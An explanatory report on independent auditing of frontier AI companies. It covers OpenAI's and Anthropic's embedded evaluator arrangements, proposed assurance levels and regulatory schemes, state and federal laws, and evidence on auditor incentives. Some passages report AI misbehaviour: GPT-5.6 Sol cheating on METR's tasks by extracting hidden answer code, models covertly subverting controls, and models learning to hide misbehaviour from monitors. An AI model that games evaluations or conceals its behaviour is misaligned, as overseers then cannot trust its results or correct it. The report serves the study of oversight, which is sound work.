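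| Evaluator | Length and team | Subject | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | No length given | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI lists models and records, not staff | Findings, after redaction |
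| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Pre-approved researchers | Findings, but none about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | No length given | Training runs, studied through the model's internals | Works at OpenAI, mainly for its researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Model testing, alignment and safeguards | Direct conversations with employees | Rules still open in September |

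Of the four jobs at OpenAI, Apollo's comes closest to an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the word, because it tests stated claims. One claim is that training gave the model no incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The others are that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will examine these claims in two stages and publish a report on each stage.

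Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review is useful because OpenAI relies on those tests when no outsider is present.

METR will examine a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and can design its own experiments. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. There is only preliminary agreement on a wider review of OpenAI's monitoring.

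Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than a check on it, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to improve safety. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an auditor to have a possible buyer as a client.

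*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's general policy on payment. The company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, and never makes payment depend on results. Some assessors decline. METR refuses money but accepts free model use. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and does not accept gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Its independence is still disputed, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has criticised its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. ITPro and Mother Jones both described the November agreements but gave no payment terms for Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

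Anthropic's partnership with Accenture promises more access than any of the four. Accenture's evaluators, led by its AI business Faculty, are to watch models during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to Anthropic employees. They may also report incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* noted that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds.

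Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It defends this as a response to urgency but argues that pooled or government money should take over in the long term. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. NPR reported that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other companies, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the day the partnership was announced, would exclude an evaluator with other significant business of this kind.

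The two companies are harder to compare than the table suggests, because Anthropic described an ambition in September, while OpenAI published working rules in November. OpenAI's rules are specific enough that critics can list its shortfalls. Anthropic's promise of direct conversations with employees is better than a list of pre-approved names, provided that legal review doesn't weaken it.

### How Apollo's rules on publication work

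To illustrate Apollo's rules, which Zvi quotes, suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend.

Apollo first has to check whether the engineer is on OpenAI's pre-approved list. If so, they can talk. If not, and the engineer approached Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI could therefore know that the engineer wants to talk before Apollo knows what the engineer wants to talk about.

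Apollo still cannot publish the story on the engineer's word. It can try to establish the fact independently, for instance by finding a gap in the monitoring logs, or it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI attests that the monitor was off, Apollo may publish that as the company's statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that the evidence is incomplete, though they might never learn that the monitor was off that weekend.

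Suppose Apollo finds the gap in the logs. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information from the report, possibly including the log extract that supports the finding. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because the finding is unfavourable. If Apollo redacts something, it can explain how this affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

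The weak point of the ban on unfavourable redactions is that it depends on OpenAI's motive. A log extract can be both confidential and embarrassing, and OpenAI will naturally cite confidentiality. Apollo's right to comment is therefore probably worth more than the ban, because Apollo can use it without proving why OpenAI objected. A sentence such as "we removed the main evidence for this finding at the company's request" would make readers suspicious, and OpenAI's managers know that. The rule on employee conversations is harder to defend. It stops Apollo from printing gossip as fact, but even if several employees independently described the same failure, Apollo could publish none of it without documents or the company's consent.

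### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an agreement can work well in practice and still leave the company with power it didn't use. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning, answers to a risk questionnaire, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

METR's main measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, produced no figure that METR considered robust. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If it excluded those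 attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR opened its post by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Both sides informally understood that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that it could publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, or as accountability that the public can rely on METR to provide.

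Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how such a right can arise. An assessor could use its work for research and publication only if the use was non-commercial, disclosed no confidential information and had OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased OpenAI models, anything the assessor discovered by using those models, and the terms of the agreement itself.

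METR's report that nothing changed is good evidence about this evaluation but much weaker evidence about evaluations in general, because the public sees only the posts that OpenAI approves. If the company had blocked one, the assessor might not have been free to mention it. But OpenAI did approve a post that disclosed OpenAI's veto and reported that its model cheated unusually often. A company determined to suppress bad news would be very unlikely to approve such a post.

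METR called the evaluation an excellent step forward and said it was glad to try out methods without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". It took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, however, the training might have worked or the model might have learned to hide its misbehavior, and METR wrote that no ordinary test before release could show which. To find out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, and OpenAI's November agreements provide part of that access.

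### The gap between the pledge and the terms

The most common complaint is that those agreements do not deliver what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages. She pointed out that an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would not feel much like an employee.

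Mother Jones added that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the evaluator's team, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. Those grounds are broad enough to cover most of what an AI company does. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit.) Zvi objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedding evaluators. OpenAI's September priorities had included a question of this kind, on whether teams followed the conditions in their safety cases.

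OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they have learned informally. Some critics partly agree. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, found the agreements reasonable as a first step towards evaluations with better scope and permissions, and Zvi was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody forced it to choose any.

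The reply is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman did not promise a pilot. It would not be sensible to give four outside teams unrestricted access to a company on the first day, and Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer exercise. Still, Altman was able to describe the access he had in mind without industry standards. The restrictions on staff also matter more than the short duration. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell evaluators informally about concerns they have not raised with management, and they count this among the risks a company has to manage. For an auditor, hearing those concerns is one of the best reasons to work on site. Auditors lose most of that benefit when they are given a list of approved staff and have to call OpenAI whenever anyone else comes forward.

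### The dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI's treatment of its staff has made the restrictions look worse. It recently dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Zvi, had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for the investigators. The three link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason was that they shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration.

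All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week there. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors really get employee-level access, and called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

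Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. If they did share material they had no right to share, a company could reasonably act on it, and the argument for audits by agreement depends on evaluators and staff keeping real secrets. The researchers also have an obvious interest in presenting their dismissal as retaliation. Whatever the reason for it, anyone can check their criticism of the November terms by comparing the published terms with Altman's promise.

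An engineer deciding whether to approach Apollo knows that Apollo would have to tell OpenAI, and that three colleagues who worked with evaluators have lost their jobs. Zvi expects this to discourage people from talking, even if the dismissals were justified. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but the letter's conditions include no similar protection for employees who speak to them.

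## The case for required audits, by private firms or public bodies

Apollo can explain redactions in its work at OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to a contract clause allowing it, and OpenAI could leave that clause out of the next contract. Many people who study audits think such agreements are too weak to rely on. They want the law to require audits on terms that the audited company doesn't write, but they disagree about who should do the audits. Some favour private auditors under public rules. Others think private auditors who compete for clients will end up pleasing them, so they want a government agency to do the testing or at least choose the auditor.

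### Four levels of assurance

A law that required only "an audit" would achieve little, because a company could comply with a short test and a favorable letter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to address this. The levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

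| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
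| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights and safety decisions as managers make them | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads the release checklists and decision records, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch careless work and cherry-picked results, but AAL-2 still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is lying.

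At AAL-3 the auditor can examine any system or decision. The auditor also uses compute accounting, or tracking what the company's chips were doing, so that a large secret training run would show up as unexplained chip time. AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would cheat whenever it could. Several teams with no shared dependencies would verify one another's work, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and pay whistleblowers who reveal unreported computing. Brundage and colleagues had in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

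They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and the top two levels possibly during 2027, if investment began soon. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but reaching that level will depend heavily on which staff OpenAI lets Apollo interview.

The levels are preliminary sketches and the cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

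### Rules for auditors and a body to enforce them

Better access helps auditors find faults but gives them no extra reason to report them. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose rules about money and careers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, perhaps in a public register, and keep audits separate from consulting. Staff moving in either direction between an AI company and an audit firm would face a cooling-off period. The field is so small that a long wait would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor with no such history.

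Standard contract terms would give companies less reason to shop around, because every auditor would have to insist on the same access and publication rights. At present each company negotiates its own agreements, mostly in private, and can turn to another evaluator if the first asks for too much. The paper also borrows a rule from financial auditing, under which an unjustified refusal of access counts against the company. This is stricter than Apollo's agreement, which lets Apollo disclose a refusal.

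The authors are least sure about who should pay for audits. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible alternatives to payment by the audited company. They do not choose among these because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3 and above. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but in September Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly.

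An outside body based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would enforce the rules. The US Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal to supervise the accountants who audit listed companies. The AI body would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do badly. One way it could inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. A significant share of the board would come from outside both the AI and audit industries, and several governments could appoint and remove board members so that no single government could take control.

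Such a body would need legislation. Until then, Brundage and colleagues rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. Such pressure may have helped produce the voluntary agreements of 2026, which left the company in charge of most of the terms.

### Private regulators with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who studies regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose giving private firms a larger role than auditors usually have. They argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They published a revised version in a law journal in 2026.

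Under one proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to develop better methods. For example, a government might set a limit on how much help a model may give to someone building a biological weapon. One regulator might have teams of biologists test the model, and another might monitor real use. The government would check whether each method worked without having to invent the methods itself.

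Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, promotes a related scheme in which the private firms are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *A Market for AI Regulation?* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, competing IVOs write and enforce the detailed standards, and companies that comply receive some protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy oversight, but Fathom's scheme is voluntary, so a reckless company could stay out even though the legal protection might attract careful ones.

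Both schemes give private firms more power than Brundage and colleagues' proposal does, because the firms would help write the standards as well as check compliance. This could keep the rules up to date when AI tests can become obsolete within months. But a lenient verifier could also weaken the standard and then certify that the company had met it.

Supporters accept that markets can't do everything. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that private governance and government can each do things the other cannot. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, has also written that licensed verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political choices.

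### Scholl's objection to competing auditors

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate, argues that competition would make verifiers less thorough. He says developers want as little oversight as possible, so a verifier wins business by being quick and cheap while meeting the government's minimum. A verifier that asked for another month of tests would lose the client to one that didn't. Scholl compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. The government had certified those agencies, and banks could switch to another if they disliked a rating.

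In many markets, customers would punish a lax inspector. Someone buying a building, for example, wants a strict fire inspection because they would bear the loss if the building burned down. But Scholl notes that much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people other than the developer and the customer. Some customers might even prefer a developer with a light-touch verifier, because they would see that developer as more focused on features.

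An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to be lenient. Suppose a verifier expects $50 million in future fees from one client, and strict work adds 30 percentage points to the chance that the client leaves. Lenient work carries a 2% chance that the government finds out and withdraws a licence worth $200 million. On average, strictness costs the verifier $15 million and leniency costs $4 million. A verifier interested only in money would be lenient until the chance of losing the licence rose above 7.5%, which is $15 million divided by $200 million.

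The example also shows how a supporter of private auditors could answer Scholl. An oversight body that regularly repeated audits could raise the chance of detection well above 2% without waiting for a disaster. But the government would also have to be willing to withdraw a licence. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few of them exist. If only three firms held licences to verify AI companies, all three would know that closing one could leave a third of the market without a verifier.

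Verifiers in Fathom's scheme also have few ways to discipline a client. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose penalties. Scholl notes that Fathom's proposal omits this power, so a verifier's main sanction is to refuse certification, which means losing the fee.

Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, shares Scholl's worry about the conflict of interest but would solve it with another private institution. Weil, a law professor who also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have good reason to hire strict auditors. This works better for losses that insurers can estimate than for an unprecedented catastrophe that could cost more than the insurer owns. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work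 best for the everyday risks of using AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies.

### Public evaluators and public assignment

A government evaluator would have no client to lose. It could also demand access by law, use classified information about weapons, and report serious findings to officials who can stop a release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models before putting them on the market.

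The common objection that governments lack the expertise is stronger in some countries than in others. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide worked on testing the safety of leading AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which made it one of the largest evaluators in the field. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The equivalent US centre had far fewer resources than the UK institute.

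Hiring is a more serious problem. AI companies can pay much more than a civil service, and work with classified information may require security clearances, which take time. Brundage and colleagues prefer a body like the PCAOB partly because it can pay more than government salaries. But private audit firms have to recruit from the same few hundred experts, although they may train new ones faster. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers to work on audits part-time, which a public evaluator could do as well.

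The risk of political pressure is harder to dismiss. Scholl raises it against Freedman's hope of separating facts from politics, writing that vaccines are safe but the facts have not protected them from politics. His argument applies at least as strongly to a government laboratory, whose budget and leadership depend on politicians. US policy on AI changed direction more than once in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an order that IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* described as a pivot towards oversight of the most powerful models. By late September, the White House was promoting voluntary pledges. A federal evaluator who found a dangerous model that autumn might have had to report it to officials who did not want new rules.

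As a compromise, companies could pay into a fund and a public body could assign each one a private auditor, perhaps at random. Auditors would then have no reason to please a company to win its next audit, and the government would not need to employ every expert itself. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. A firm that invented a better test would get no more work than one that used an old one.

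That objection applies mainly to purely random assignment. A public body could give more work to auditors whose findings held up when someone repeated the audit, so that firms competed on accuracy. It would need a good measure of accuracy, which is hard to get when nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Assignment would also change little if only two or three firms were qualified and one of them already sold other services to the company. Still, assignment addresses Scholl's main complaint more directly than licensing does, because it takes the choice of auditor away from the client, while licensing only tries to punish the worst results of that choice.

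### What the law requires in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen private auditors whom the company selects.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who must have an outside audit or evaluation | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Developers that sign it | The company has to find the evaluator |
| Illinois Act | Signed; audits from 2028 | Developers of leading models with revenue above $500 million | The company chooses and may pay |
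| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody, under these two laws | A company that wants an audit hires a registered auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nobody | Does not apply |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill in committee | Large developers | The company chooses and may pay |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill in committee | Very large developers | The company chooses from licensed firms |
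| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | Developers above a computing threshold | The Energy Department does the testing |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that sets out ways for developers to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market, if they can find qualified evaluators. In return, regulators presume that signatories comply with the Act. As of January 2026, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed. Exempting companies that cannot find an evaluator is reasonable while so few exist, but it gives a company that wants to avoid evaluation little reason to search hard.

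Illinois is the first US state to require leading AI developers to have independent audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July and that the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The California and New York laws on leading developers do not require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

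Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, the developer hires its own auditor. It may pay for the work, but payment cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and sends the same copy to the state. These rules address bribery and shared ownership, but a company can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

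The Illinois audit also checks only whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework, which must cover topics that the law lists. A company with a weak framework could therefore follow it and pass. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addressed who could do the audits but not the lack of standards. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues had found in January that no accepted set of sufficiently detailed criteria existed for leading AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the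 bill.

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring leading developers to hire them. Under two laws signed on 9 September 2026, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. A second, voluntary tier gives government credentials to IVOs. Developers don't need an audit to do business in the state, but having one can help reduce their legal liability for harm. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of this work and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside leading AI companies. California does require operators of companion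 chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

New York dropped its audit requirement in March 2026. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended version requires them only to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. Other states are moving cautiously. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary IVO pilot in May, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether to license IVOs.

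### The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It has two tiers. A large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check compliance with its own safety framework, on terms close to those in Illinois. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models it used only internally.

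This second tier would give auditors a much stronger position than the voluntary agreements of 2026. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not hold back a finished report. Officials could challenge redactions and order extra assessments, for example to check an earlier finding. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

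Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising one to date, because verifiers could change their methods as the technology changed. Fathom supports it too. Scholl's objection still applies, since very large developers would choose their own IVO. The bill bans paying the annual auditor by results, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations. Its safety test is also loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about that.

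The bill contains a partial answer to Scholl. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give auditors a reason to put bad news in writing. But the bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless victims could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want some legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse the riskiest work, but only for those who follow good practice. Under the bill, a merely careless IVO could lose its licence but would not owe victims damages.

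Size thresholds leave another gap. Both tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a company that spent billions on training but sold nothing would escape the audits, as it would under the Illinois threshold. The bill also lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, which could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

A required audit also needs consequences. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors inside a company pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release models. None of the laws in Illinois, California or New York requires a company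 to stop work in this way because of an auditor's finding.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Dario Amodei has moved from offering access voluntarily to asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Such a law would prevent a company from quietly narrowing its own pledge, as critics say OpenAI did. Lawmakers would still have to decide who hires the evaluators. Anthropic currently chooses and pays its own.

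## Whether choosing and paying the auditor changes the findings

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the normal one. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the audited party pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. Companies have also long hired their own accountants. It is hard to tell from audit reports alone whether this arrangement makes the findings more favourable, because a clean report may come from a lenient auditor or from a company without problems, and careful companies may prefer careful auditors. To separate these explanations, researchers need a second source of accurate information about each company and some companies that did not choose their auditor, and a field experiment in India had both.

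### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have an outside environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the firm. The rules looked strict on paper: audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

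*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

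| | Usual arrangement | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the repeat checks |

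Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the usual arrangement, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check.

The gap was large for particles in chimney gas, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The repeat checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been aiming for just under the limit to save money, the repeat checks would have clustered there too.

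Across all pollutants, the repeat checks found 56% of readings at these plants within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. The auditors therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

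Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Because the firm's skill and general honesty stay the same in this comparison, the difference can't be explained by the new rules attracting more honest firms. This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change what an auditor reports.

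About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, so its size is less certain than its direction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

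Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is because honest reports led to cleaner plants where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over the limit.

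### Why payment alone cannot take the credit

The experiment introduced the new rules together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. It therefore can't show what would have happened if plants had kept choosing their auditors and only the source of the auditors' pay had changed.

One hint is that auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before any bonus for accuracy. Their reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus was introduced, although something else could have changed over the same period. Another hint is that audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the usual arrangement, presumably because they realised those audits might be checked too.

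Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Repeat checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Paying auditors from a central fund has the same weakness if plants can choose which auditor the fund pays.

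Gujarat adopted most of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that academic auditors recheck the work, but its summary mentions no bonus for accuracy. 3ie, which supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to an unusual consensus among the regulator, auditors and factories that the old system did not work. AI companies and their critics are far from a similar consensus.

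### Bias that auditors do not notice

A company's influence on AI evaluators is more likely to work through their honest judgement than through deliberate fabrication, which few people accuse them of. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction", meaning that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

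Three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) give some idea of how being hired by a company can affect an auditor's judgment. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one case, a company had bought a loss-making football team for $200 million and recorded $212 million of "goodwill", an intangible asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor.

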